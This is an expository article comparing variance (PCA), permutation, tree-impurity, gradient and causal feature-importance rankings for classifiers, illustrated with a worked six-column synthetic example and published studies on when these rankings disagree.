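# Causal attribution, variance and feature importance: when explanations of a classifier disagree

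## What do variance, permutation, tree and causal rankings measure?

Feature importance techniques rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much each one matters. Banks can use such a ranking to explain a refused loan, and biologists can use one to pick the genes for their next experiment. The techniques define importance differently, and they often rank different inputs first.

The models discussed here are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay. A classifier works on a table in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, such as income or age. Many classifiers compute a single number from the row, the score, and put the case in class 1 if the score is above a threshold and in class 0 otherwise. The formula for the score usually comes from a learning algorithm, which searches a large family of formulas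 for one that makes few errors on past cases with known classes. The formula it finds is the fitted model. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) points out that this search selects for accuracy and not for readability, so a fitted model can be hard to understand even for someone who has every number in it. An importance ranking is one attempt to get around this problem by ordering the features from most to least important.

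### Four families of ranking

Variance rankings come from principal component analysis. The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. A principal component is a direction in feature space, in effect a weighted mix of the columns. The first component captures as much of the data's variance as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. A feature's weight in a component is its loading, and features with large loadings on the leading components rank highest. The method uses only the table of features, without a classifier or anyone's true class, so two classifiers that treat the same table in opposite ways get the same ranking.

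Permutation importance needs a fitted model. The analyst shuffles the values of one column across the cases, runs the model again without refitting it, and records how much the error rises or how many predictions change. Shuffling a column that the model ignores changes nothing. Perturbation is a related method in which the analyst changes one entry slightly and observes the score. Both methods measure how the fitted model responds to altered input.

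A decision tree is a classifier made of yes-or-no questions, each usually about one feature ("is the income above 30,000?"). The fitting algorithm picks each question to make the two resulting groups less mixed in class than the original group. Impurity importance credits each feature with the total reduction in mixing from its questions, averaged over the trees if the model is a forest (a collection of many trees). The ranking therefore describes how the model was fitted. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compared many methods on ten synthetic datasets, using the known formula behind the data in place of a trained model. It fitted a tree only for impurity importance, which can't be computed without one. If a classifier is not a tree, an analyst can train a surrogate tree to imitate its outputs and rank the features by the surrogate's impurity importance.

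Causal attribution ranks features by what happens when someone sets one of them to a chosen value. Many versions divide the credit using Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features to an explanation. Causal attribution overlaps with permutation, since shuffling a column also intervenes on the classifier's input. But "setting a feature" can also mean changing something about a person, which may give a very different result.

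### Three questions under one word

The word "importance" covers at least three questions: what varies in the data, what the model uses, and what in the world would change the prediction or the true outcome. Raskutti and colleagues argue that disagreements over what counts as relevant often matter more than differences between the algorithms that estimate relevance.

The right question depends on who is asking. Freiesleben gives the example of a model that predicts strokes. A physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model relied on, while an insurer worries about whether clients can game it. A scientist hopes to discover unknown predictors of stroke and is only secondarily interested in the model. A patient wants to know how to lower the risk. Freiesleben sorts these questions by whether the explanation concerns the model or the phenomenon behind it, and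 by whether it concerns association or causation. All four questions relate a feature to either the prediction or the stroke, whereas variance is measured from the feature alone. The variance of blood pressure among patients would be the same if nobody had ever recorded a stroke.

*Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) criticizes almost all ranking algorithms in practical use for relying on a fitted model. When four different models of the widely used Boston data set, which has 13 features, were ranked with SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, the importances differed meaningfully. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about Boston. But if the goal is to learn what each model uses, models that work differently ought to get different rankings.

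Explanations of a single model can also differ depending on whether they describe the model or the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while another gave it some of the other features' credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues do not regard either result as a mistake, because the two suit different purposes. A refused loan applicant needs to know about the bank's particular model. A biologist looking for genes that determine the response to a drug does not care about one particular model, and has good reason to want the credit spread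 over all the genes that carry information.

### Causal vocabulary at a hospital door

The question about what would change things requires some terms from causal inference, which an everyday example can introduce. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that wants to admit only tested and low-risk visitors. A model predicts which visitors without a recent test certificate are infected with Covid. Suppose the entrance form asks about vaccination, cough, fever and zip code.

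A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. Here, arrows run from vaccination to infection (vaccination lowers the risk) and from infection to both cough and fever. The diagram is also called a directed acyclic graph, "acyclic" because following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. *Causal Inference* (2025) lists these graphs as one of three major frameworks for causal questions, along with potential outcomes and structural equation models.

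Infection is a mediator between vaccination and cough because vaccination affects coughing through it. Infection is also a confounder of cough and fever because it causes both, which makes them correlated even though neither causes the other in this graph. If vaccination rates differ between districts, the zip code is correlated with vaccination and serves as a proxy for it. A learning algorithm can then make good use of the zip code, even though it does not itself affect whether anyone is infected.

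An intervention on the input changes one number fed to the classifier while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, if the receptionist types "no cough" for a visitor who coughs, the prediction may flip even though the visitor's health hasn't changed. An intervention in the world, written do(X = x), sets a real quantity and lets everything it causes change too. Under do(vaccination = yes), the risk of infection falls and coughs and fevers become rarer, so several entries on the form may change together.

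*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components* (DEDACT; König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) uses "variable" for the real-world quantity and "feature" for the model's input. In its example, a model uses zip code and job experience but does not directly use ethnicity, which is associated with zip code. The permutation importance of ethnicity is zero, which correctly describes what the model uses. But the predictions still contain information about ethnicity through zip code, and an auditor who looked only at the permutation ranking would miss it.

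Setting a value also differs from observing it. Visitors who do not cough are less likely to have a fever, because fewer of them are infected. But suppressing a visitor's cough does not change whether they have a fever. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) bases its account of feature relevance on this difference. It also points out that the only causal knowledge an analyst needs to intervene on an algorithm's input is that the input numbers cause the output. For an intervention in the world, the analyst needs a causal graph or an experiment, which the classifier does not provide.

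The question about the world mentions both the prediction and the true outcome because an intervention can change one without changing the other. Taking cough drops is a real intervention that changes what the visitor enters under "cough" and may change the prediction, but it doesn't affect the infection. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) notes that a variable can be causal for the prediction without being causal for the target. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a response that changes only the prediction "gaming", and one that brings about a positive change in the true outcome "improvement". *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of gaming from lending, where people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score without becoming more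 likely to repay. The paper also models how a change in one feature passes along the causal graph to other features and to the true outcome.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue that the hospital's model can reasonably rely on coughs, because symptoms can be highly predictive and a model that relied on them less might predict worse. Cough can therefore rightly stand near the top of a ranking of what the model uses and at the very bottom of a ranking of what would reduce infections.

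### One prediction or the whole model

A local ranking concerns one prediction, such as why a hospital turned a particular visitor away, while a global ranking concerns the model as a whole. The two can differ without contradiction. For example, Janzing and colleagues observe that in a model that simply adds up its inputs, a feature whose value equals its mean contributes nothing to that case's deviation from the average output, however much the feature matters in other cases.

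Principal components, permutation importance and impurity importance are global measures. Nudges and Shapley values usually start with a single case, and analysts make them global by averaging over many cases. Chen and colleagues ranked genes by the average magnitude of their Shapley values. Analysts need to take the magnitude before averaging, because otherwise a feature that pushes half the cases up and the other half down could average to zero.

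*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) distinguishes four settings, according to whether importance is local or global and whether it concerns the data or the model. It finds that studies covering several of these settings often do not state how the values in one should relate to the values in another. Terminology also varies. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) reserves "importance" for a feature's influence on how well the model predicts, and uses "feature effect" for how the prediction changes with the feature's value. Under these definitions, nudging a feature's value measures an effect, and shuffling its values measures importance only if the analyst records the model's error.

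### The six-column example

A small artificial classifier lets us compare the methods on equal terms because we know its exact formula and the origin of every column. Its six features are all Gaussian (their values follow the bell curve) with mean zero.

| Feature | Where its values come from | Variance | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | drawn independently of everything else | 100 | 0 |
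| A | drawn independently | 1 | 0 |
| B1, B2, B3 | each equals A plus its own independent noise of variance 1 | 2 each | 1 each |
| D | drawn independently of everything else | 0.01 | 25 |

The classifier computes

score = B1 + B2 + B3 + 25D

and assigns class 1 when the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. It never reads N or A.

The score has a variance of 18.25. B1, B2 and B3 all contain A, so their sum is 3A plus three independent noise terms. Tripling A multiplies its variance by nine, so 3A contributes 9, and the noise terms add 3. The last term, 25D, contributes 625 × 0.01 = 6.25. The score therefore typically lies about 4.3 from zero, on either side equally often, so half of all cases fall into class 1.

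Any two of the B columns have a correlation of 0.5, and A has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. In the causal graph, arrows run from A to B1, B2 and B3, and from these three and D to the score. N has no arrows. A is thus a confounder of the B columns, and the B columns are mediators between A and the score. The score determines the class without noise, and there is no separate true outcome, so the classifier's error is zero on data that has not been shuffled or altered.

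## When is variance a poor guide to importance?

When a score is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature contributes its variance times the square of its weight to the score's variance. Ranking features by variance alone ignores the weights, so it works tolerably well if they are similar in size but badly if they differ a lot. In the six-column example, the weights range from 0 for N to 25 for D.

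### From a table of numbers to a ranking

Principal component analysis (PCA) first centers the table by subtracting each column's mean from its values. It then computes the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each feature. The diagonal entries are the features' variances. Every other entry is the covariance of two features, which is the average product of their centered values. The covariance is positive if the two features tend to be high together.

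The analysis then looks for the direction in which the data vary most. In *Beyond Feature Importance*, Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) write this as an optimization over all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, choosing the set that gives the weighted sum of the columns the largest variance. Without the restriction on the squares, bigger weights would increase the variance. The solution is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretch factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. Six features give six components, which are this eigenvector and the five others at right angles to it, in order of their eigenvalues.

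This produces a ranking of components, and an analyst who wants a ranking of features has to convert it. One option is to look only at the first component and rank the features by the size of their loadings. Connor and colleagues read loadings this way: a large loading of either sign indicates importance, and two features with opposite signs tend to move in opposite directions. Another option uses several components. The analyst squares a feature's loading on each component, multiplies by that component's eigenvalue, and adds up the results:

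importance of feature j = λ₁v₁ⱼ² + λ₂v₂ⱼ² + …

Here λ₁ is the first eigenvalue and v₁ⱼ is the loading of feature j on the first component. If the sum runs over all the components, it equals the variance of feature j, because the eigenvectors and eigenvalues together rebuild the covariance matrix exactly and the sum is its j-th diagonal entry. An analyst who keeps every component therefore ranks the features by variance, and could have done so without finding the components. The ranking can differ only if the analyst drops some components, and the usual rule is to drop those with the least variance.

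### Variance in the six-column example

N and D are independent of everything else, so each forms a component by itself. The other four components mix A with the B columns. The last column of this table shows how much of the score's variance of 18.25 comes from each component.

| Component | Variance | Share of the data's variance | Share of the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 93.4% | 0% |
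| A and the B columns rising together | 4.79 | 4.5% | 65.2% |
| Differences among the B columns (two components) | 1 each | 0.9% each | 0% |
| A against the B columns | 0.21 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| D | 0.01 | under 0.01% | 34.2% |

The feature ranking is N (100), then the B columns (2 each), then A (1), then D (0.01). It puts a column that the classifier ignores at the top and the column with the largest weight at the bottom.

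Suppose an analyst keeps the first two components, which hold 97.9% of the data's variance, and discards the rest as noise. The best possible classifier built on those two components would agree with the original on about 80% of cases. Adding the component with under 0.01% of the variance would raise agreement to between 97% and 98%.

### Units and standardizing

Variance also depends on the units of measurement. If D is a length measured in meters with a variance of 0.01, measuring it in millimeters raises its variance to 10,000 and moves D from last place to first. With a weight of 0.025 on D instead of 25, the classifier would still make the same predictions.

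Cook and Forzani (2008), in *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression*, list this dependence on scale as one of two long-standing concerns about using principal components for prediction. The other is that the components are computed from the features alone, so there is no reason in principle for the leading ones to carry the information about the response, the quantity to predict. A common fix for the scale problem is to standardize, dividing each column by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance) so that every column has a variance of 1.

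But if every feature has the same variance, the sum over all components gives every feature the same importance. In the six-column example N and D tie, along with everything else. Keeping fewer components breaks the tie, but the result depends on how many the analyst keeps. The standardized table has components with variances of 2.82, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.18, which lead to these scores:

| Columns and components used | N | A | Each B | D |
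|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw columns, all six components | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Standardized, first component | 0 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Standardized, first three components | 1 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Standardized, all six components | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one component, A ranks first because it is correlated with all three B columns, although the classifier does not use it. With three components, which account for 80% of the variance, N and D move from joint last to joint first. The ranking does not separate N, which has no effect on the score, from D at any setting.

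Keeping exactly two components is also a problem because the second and third have equal variances, so any direction that mixes N and D is an equally good second component. In a real sample, random variation in the data would determine which one is found. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) proposes interpreting the subspace spanned by such ill-defined components rather than the components themselves. Here, that subspace is the plane spanned by N and D. This prevents an analyst from reading meaning into an arbitrary mixture, but it does not distinguish N from D.

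Cook and Forzani also use the response in the calculation. Their method first predicts each feature from the response, which for a two-class problem means taking the feature's average within each class. It then rescales the features so that the remaining variation, which is the variation within classes, is equal in every direction, and runs ordinary PCA. If a direction still has more variance than the others, it is because the classes differ along it. In the six-column example, with the assigned class as the response, the method returns a direction proportional to the classifier's weights: 0 for N and A, 1 for each B, and 25 for D. The method assumes that the features are Gaussian within each class, which isn't quite true here, but the direction is still correct. If someone changes the units of D, its weight changes to compensate.

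### Can small components matter outside of invented examples?

The six-column example was built to embarrass variance rankings, so it says little about how often they fail on real data. Statisticians have argued about this since 1957, when, according to Díaz-Pachón, Rao and Dazard (2019), in *On the explanatory power of principal components*, both the first recommendation to use principal components in regression and the first criticism of it appeared. (Regression predicts a number instead of a class, but the issue is the same.)

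Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, wrote that the original idea had been to check each component's association with the response. Later textbooks replaced this with a rule of keeping the components with large variances. One of them, by Mosteller and Tukey, argued that small components are unlikely to matter because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe answered with four cases in which nature was mean:

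- In a chemical engineering problem with nine variables, six components were important. One of them was the eighth, with 0.06% of the variance.
- In a forecast of the monsoon's onset from ten weather variables, the three best components were the eighth, the second and the tenth, in that order. The tenth had less than 1% of the variance.
- In an economic problem with six variables, the fourth and fifth components both belonged in the regression, with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance.
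- At Cardiff Airport, the last component of the weather data held 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of the height of the cloud base.

In the Cardiff case, the height of the cloud base depends on humidity. One measure of humidity at the surface is the gap between the temperature and the dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapor). Temperature and dewpoint usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. PCA therefore ranks the sum near the top and the difference at the bottom. The same thing can happen whenever the response depends on the difference between two strongly correlated features.

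Varadhan's mailing-list post *Principal Component Analysis* (2008) summarizes Hadi and Ling's theorem that if the true weights point exactly along one component, that component explains everything the features can explain about the response, and the others contribute nothing. This holds even for the last component, which has the least variance, because the components are uncorrelated and the others cannot substitute for it. A classifier that used only D would be an example of this extreme case.

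Jolliffe's cases show that small components can matter. He suspected that such cases were common, but four selected examples can't show how common they are. Many analysts had instead found that the response was highly correlated with the leading components. In *On Principal Components and Regression*, Artemiou and Li (2009) tried to explain why this happens so often when there seems to be no logical reason for it. According to Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, their result is that the response is more likely to be close to a higher-ranked component than to a lower-ranked one.

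The result assumes that the weights do not depend on the variances. The correlation between a weighted sum and a component is proportional to the component's weight times its standard deviation. If the weights point in a uniformly random direction, no component tends to have a larger weight than another, so the component with more variance usually has the stronger correlation. For two components with variances λ₁ and λ₂, the probability that the first has the stronger correlation is (2/π) × arctan(√(λ₁/λ₂)). This is 50% for equal variances and about 70% if the first variance is four times the second. For N and D, whose variances differ by a factor of 10,000, the component with more variance has the stronger correlation in 99.4% of cases, and the six-column classifier is one of the other 0.6%.

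Later papers supported and extended the result. *Principal Component Regression Revisited* (Ni, 2011) supported it in a different way. *Predictive power of principal components for single-index model and sufficient dimension reduction* extended it to models in which the response depends on a weighted sum through some other function, as the class in the six-column example depends on the score through a threshold. *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) extended it to a more general class of predictors, which can include entire curves.

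Díaz-Pachón and colleagues instead compare components with the original features. They conclude that a given component explains the response better than a given feature with a probability of at least one half, rising to about 0.68 as the number of features grows. The higher figure is doubtful because their setup draws the response and the features in uniformly random directions. The response's angle to the component and its angle to the feature are then independent and have the same distribution, so each angle should be the smaller one exactly half the time. In any case, the argument doesn't depend on how much variance a component has, so it can't support ranking by variance.

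The random-direction argument is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that large components predict well only by coincidence. But its conclusion depends on the units, because weights that are uniformly random for a table in meters are no longer so after someone converts a column to millimeters. Standardizing reduces the advantage of N over D from 99.4% to 50%. The argument also describes a tendency over many randomly drawn problems, whereas an analyst with a fitted classifier can look at how that classifier uses its features. Its weights are not random draws, because the learning algorithm adjusts them to improve accuracy and will put a large weight on a low-variance feature if that improves the predictions.

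### Three comparisons on data

Brummelhuis and Luo (2017), in *CDS Rate Construction Methods by Machine Learning Techniques*, tested how many principal components a classifier needs. A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its price shows how risky traders think the borrower is. Many companies have no actively traded swaps, so Brummelhuis and Luo trained classifiers to match each of these companies to a similar one that does. The 16 features came from the 100 days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008. They included volatilities and default probabilities, and many were strongly correlated. The researchers replaced the features with their principal components and added these one at a time.

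The first principal component explained 97.7% of the variance, and the first two together explained 99.4%. With only the first, the 17 classifiers had accuracies between 29% and 54%. A support vector machine, one of the better classifiers, went from 54% with one component to 75% with two, 93% with four and 96% with five. Accuracy levelled off for most classifiers between five and seven components. Linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method, reached only 74% with ten components but 95% with thirteen, although the three added components each explained less than 0.01% of the variance. Brummelhuis and Luo concluded that the share of variance explained is not a good predictor of accuracy, and they advised caution about using PCA to reduce the number of features. This is a single dataset from an unusual period in the markets, but it fits the pattern Jolliffe described.

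The rankings agreed better in a study of diabetes. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a small neural network to predict the diagnosis from eight features, with 82.5% accuracy on test data. They computed Sobol indices, which split the variance of the network's output into shares due to each input and to combinations of inputs. Glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest. PCA on the clinical data ranked glucose, body mass index, insulin and blood pressure highest.

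Miao and Matveev also retrained the network on what they considered the four most influential features (glucose, body mass index, age and insulin) and got an accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 69% for the other four. PCA's top four included three of the stronger features, but had blood pressure instead of age. Two lists of four drawn at random from eight features share at least three entries about a quarter of the time, so this overlap is weak evidence that PCA identifies the influential features. Miao and Matveev also note that the differences between features were smaller under PCA than in the Sobol analysis.

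Connor and colleagues ran a larger test, with known answers, to find out which methods can identify the features that define a cluster, such as a subgroup of patients. They generated 120 datasets with 500 rows and between 10 and 100 columns of random values, and planted a pattern in two to four of the columns by altering 80% of the rows. In some datasets the chosen columns took high or low values, in some they rose and fell together, and other datasets had other kinds of pattern. The team tested PCA, a random forest and LIME. They trained the forest as a surrogate to recognize members of the cluster and scored the columns by permutation importance. LIME explains single predictions with weighted rules and doesn't give each column one importance score. They judged PCA and the forest by the share of planted columns that reached the top of the ranking.

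| Planted pattern | Forest with permutation | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns positively correlated | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Four columns positively correlated | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Three columns negatively correlated | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Two columns high | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Two columns low | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Three columns low | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Two columns high and two low | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Four columns switching between high and low | 0.88 | 1.00 |

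Over all twelve patterns, the forest averaged 0.96 and PCA averaged 0.76. PCA did best on patterns that create shared variation, such as positive correlations, and beat the forest on some of them. It did worst when the planted columns were simply low. As the number of columns grew, the forest stayed accurate but PCA's accuracy declined. Connor and colleagues attribute the decline to the added noise columns, whose variance increasingly determines the leading components.

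This comparison is limited evidence about variance, partly because the forest learned from labels that marked the members of the cluster, while PCA had only the cluster's own rows. The gap between high and low patterns is also strange. PCA should do equally well on both, because reversing the sign of a column changes neither its variance nor the size of its loadings. The gap probably comes from how the datasets were made or scored. The results for correlated columns are easier to trust, since they follow from how PCA works.

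### Variance inside a neural network

Researchers also apply PCA to a network's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons pass from one layer to the next. The columns of the table are then neurons instead of inputs, and they hope the leading components will show what the network computes.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this on a task with a known answer in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a small network on rows of 32 zeros and ones to report two independent properties of each row. They call these properties features, using the word more broadly than to mean an input column. The easy property was the value of one particular input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is difficult to learn because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. After training,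 the network reported both properties perfectly on rows it had not trained on.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then measured how strongly each property showed up in the last layer before the output. They predicted the layer's activations from the property's value and recorded the share of the variance that this explained, which was over 50% for the easy property and only around 5% for the hard one. Yet both properties have the same role from that layer on, since a single linear step extracts each of them. In a plot of the first two principal components, the rows form two clusters that match the easy property, with almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network had not learned the hard property.

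The hard property resembles column D in the six-column example. A feature with small variance can still be important if the next step multiplies it by a large weight.

The gap has at least two causes. One is the order of learning, because properties that the network learns first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, although the easy property still dominated. The other cause is that a network can use different intermediate steps to work out whether a sum is odd, which spreads the relevant variance over many patterns of activity. Looking for the hard property in only one form therefore missed part of its variance. When the researchers also counted the variance due to every combination of the four inputs, and trained the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

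Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in other kinds of networks, including transformers, the design behind most language models. They also found that architecture, training method and task can interact to shift or even reverse the bias. An analyst therefore can't correct for it with a simple rule, such as assuming that hard properties are always ten times more important than they look.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. When Lampinen and colleagues compared activations, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. They see this as a warning for neuroscience, where researchers often judge a model's match to the brain by how much variance in brain activity it explains.

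### Applying PCA to the classifier's gradients

PCA can describe a classifier if the table contains information about it. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* (Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues, 2014) uses the classifier's gradients. The gradient at a given case lists, for each feature, how fast the output changes if that feature increases slightly while the others stay fixed. The output has to be a continuous quantity such as the score, because the class changes only at the threshold. Koyamada and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a class.

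The method computes the gradient for every case, multiplies its entries in pairs, and averages the products over the cases. These averages form a matrix that replaces the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each feature's average squared gradient, an older measure of sensitivity that treats features one at a time. Its first eigenvector is the combination of features to which the classifier is most sensitive, and the later eigenvectors follow in decreasing order of sensitivity.

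In the six-column example, the gradient is the same for every case, with values of 0 for N and A, 1 for each B, and 25 for D. Only one component has any sensitivity, and D has a loading of 0.998 on it, compared with 0.04 for each B. This puts D first, with N and A tied for last. The example also shows why principal sensitivity analysis has to skip the centering step of ordinary PCA, since subtracting the average from a constant gradient would leave only zeros.

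Gradients also depend on units, but in the opposite direction from variances. Measuring D in millimeters cuts its gradient to 0.025, below those of the B columns. With standardized columns, the gradients are 2.5 for D, about 1.4 for each B, and still zero for N and A. This ranking is usable here because the differences between features come from the classifier, not from the variances that standardizing removes.

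Koyamada and colleagues tried the method on networks that recognize digits. On artificial digits, which always appear in the same position, the first component gave opposite signs to strokes that should be present in a given digit and strokes that should be absent. The older measure cannot make this distinction, since squaring removes the signs. Lower-ranked components were sometimes more useful for a specific question. The network was more sensitive to the third component than to the first when telling a 9 from a 4, because the third was concentrated on the top stroke, which only the 9 has.

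The results were harder to interpret for real handwriting, where the position and slant of a digit vary between images. The same pixel can be part of a stroke in one image and part of the background in another, so its average sensitivity has no clear meaning.

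## How do correlated features distort permutation scores?

Correlation between features can lower or raise a feature's permutation importance. It lowers the score when training divides the weight among several similar features, because shuffling any one of them then reduces the model's performance only slightly. It raises the score when shuffling produces rows unlike any in the training data, on which a flexible model's predictions can be badly wrong.

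### What a shuffle measures

Permutation importance is the rise in a fitted model's error after an analyst shuffles the values in one column. Averaging over repeated shuffles removes most of the random variation in the score.

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. He measured the error on "out-of-bag" cases, so each tree predicted only cases it had not trained on. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, note that the same idea works for any model. It also takes little computation because it requires no retraining. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later studied the average over all possible shuffles. In 2019 they also proposed computing a feature's importance for every model that predicts almost as well as the best one, because equally accurate models can rely on different features.

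For a weighted sum, the importance has a simple formula. Suppose the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Replacing a case's value x with another case's value x′ changes the prediction by w(x′ − x), where w is the feature's weight. If the model was perfectly accurate before the shuffle, its squared error rises from zero to w²(x′ − x)². The squared difference between two random draws from a column averages twice the column's variance, so

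importance of feature j = 2 × wⱼ² × variance of feature j

Hooker and Mentch prove that this also holds on the training data for imperfect linear models fitted by least squares, because the errors of such a model are uncorrelated with every feature and cancel out on average. The formula corrects the variance ranking by including the weights. It does not include correlations between features, so once the weights are fixed, a linear model's permutation importances are the same whether its features are independent or almost identical.

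The six-column classifier outputs a class, so the natural measure of error is the share of predictions that flip. The scores before and after the shuffle are both Gaussian with mean zero. If their correlation is r, they have opposite signs, and the prediction flips, in a fraction arccos(r)/π of cases. This fraction is zero if r = 1 and one half if r = 0.

Shuffling D replaces D's contribution to the score, which has a variance of 6.25, and keeps the contribution of the B columns, which has a variance of 12. The old and new scores therefore have a correlation of 12/18.25, or 0.66, and 27.2% of predictions flip. Shuffling any one of B1, B2 and B3 gives a correlation of 0.88 and flips 15.5%. Shuffling A or N flips nothing, because the classifier does not use them. The permutation ranking puts D first and N joint last, whereas the variance ranking put N first and D last.

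### Nudging instead of shuffling

Perturbation methods either add a fixed step to the feature in every row or use the gradient. The altered rows stay close to real ones, so correlation causes less trouble than it does with shuffling, but perturbation has three problems of its own.

The choice of units affects fixed steps as well as gradients. Adding 0.1 to column D raises the score by 2.5 and flips 22% of the six-column classifier's predictions, while adding 0.1 to B1 flips only 0.9%. But 0.1 is a full standard deviation for D and a small fraction of one for B1. Adding one standard deviation to each column flips 22% of predictions for D and 13% for B1, so D's lead shrinks from a factor of about 24 to 1.7.

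Saturation is another problem, because many classifiers turn the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve that is steep near the threshold and almost flat far from it. With the common logistic curve, a score of 8 corresponds to a probability of 99.97%, and the gradient is about 750 times smaller than at the threshold. An analyst looking only at such cases might conclude that no feature matters. Hooker and Mentch point out that if no observed cases lie near a threshold, every gradient will be small, even though the model's predictions may differ greatly across it.

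The last problem is that gradients with opposite signs cancel when they are averaged over many cases. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) describes a common fix, reporting the standard deviation of the gradients next to their mean. If both are near zero, the feature has no effect. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear. A large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear effect. Another option is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared gradient.

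Even the root mean square can understate a feature that matters a lot in a few cases. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 0.5 everywhere, and another has a gradient of 4 in 1% of cases and zero in the rest. The root mean squares are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first feature ranks higher, even though the second feature's largest gradient is eight times as large. Pizarroso and colleagues propose plotting a family of averages for each feature, from the average size of the gradients, through the root mean square, to the maximum. A steeply rising curve shows that the feature's influence is concentrated in some part of the data.

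### How correlation lowers importance

Suppose a linear model uses one feature with a variance of 1 and a weight of 3, which gives it a permutation importance of 2 × 9 = 18. If the table instead has three identical copies of this feature and the learning algorithm gives each a weight of 1, the predictions stay the same, but each copy has an importance of 2, and the three add up to only 6. Random forests also tend to divide importance among similar features, because each split considers only a random selection of the features, so a feature is often used in splits where a similar one wasn't available.

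The B columns show a milder version of this effect because all three contain A, though they are not copies. When the analyst shuffles B1, the classifier still receives A through B2 and B3, and most of its predictions stay the same. If the analyst shuffles all three B columns but keeps each case's three values together, 38.9% of predictions flip. The B columns therefore rank above D (27.2%) as a group, though each ranks below it individually.

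With squared error on the score, each B has an importance of 4 and the group has an importance of 24, twice the sum of its members' importances. Hooker and Mentch note that an analyst can't recover the joint importance of correlated features from their individual importances.

### How correlation raises importance

Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates combinations that do not occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. After pregnancy status is shuffled, the model makes predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and its output for them depends on quirks of the learning algorithm.

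Hooker and Mentch, joined by Zhou in the 2021 journal version, measured the effect in a simulation where they knew each feature's true weight. They generated a response from ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first five had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the other four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent except for the first two, whose correlation they could adjust. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time and averaged the feature rankings over 50 repetitions.

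Without correlation, the linear models, forests and neural networks all ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9 between two features, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the three others with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. In a variation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of the correlated features to 0.8 and changed the number of cases. More data removed the inflation of these features' scores when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, even with 5,000 cases.

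They explained the forests' behavior with a smaller example, in which the response depended only on x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. In a plot of the two features, the cases lie along the diagonal from low values of both to high values of both, and two corners are empty. A tree cuts this plot into rectangles and predicts the average response of the training cases in each. Every rectangle must contain training cases, so one that covers an empty corner must also reach one end of the diagonal. If a shuffle gives a high x₂ to a case with a low x₁, the case can land in a rectangle whose training cases are high in both features. Its prediction then changes a lot, so x₂ receives importance although it has no effect on the response.

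This explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why two equally relevant features both gain it. For that case, Hooker and Mentch add that trees split more often on two correlated features with similar effects because their combined signal is strong.

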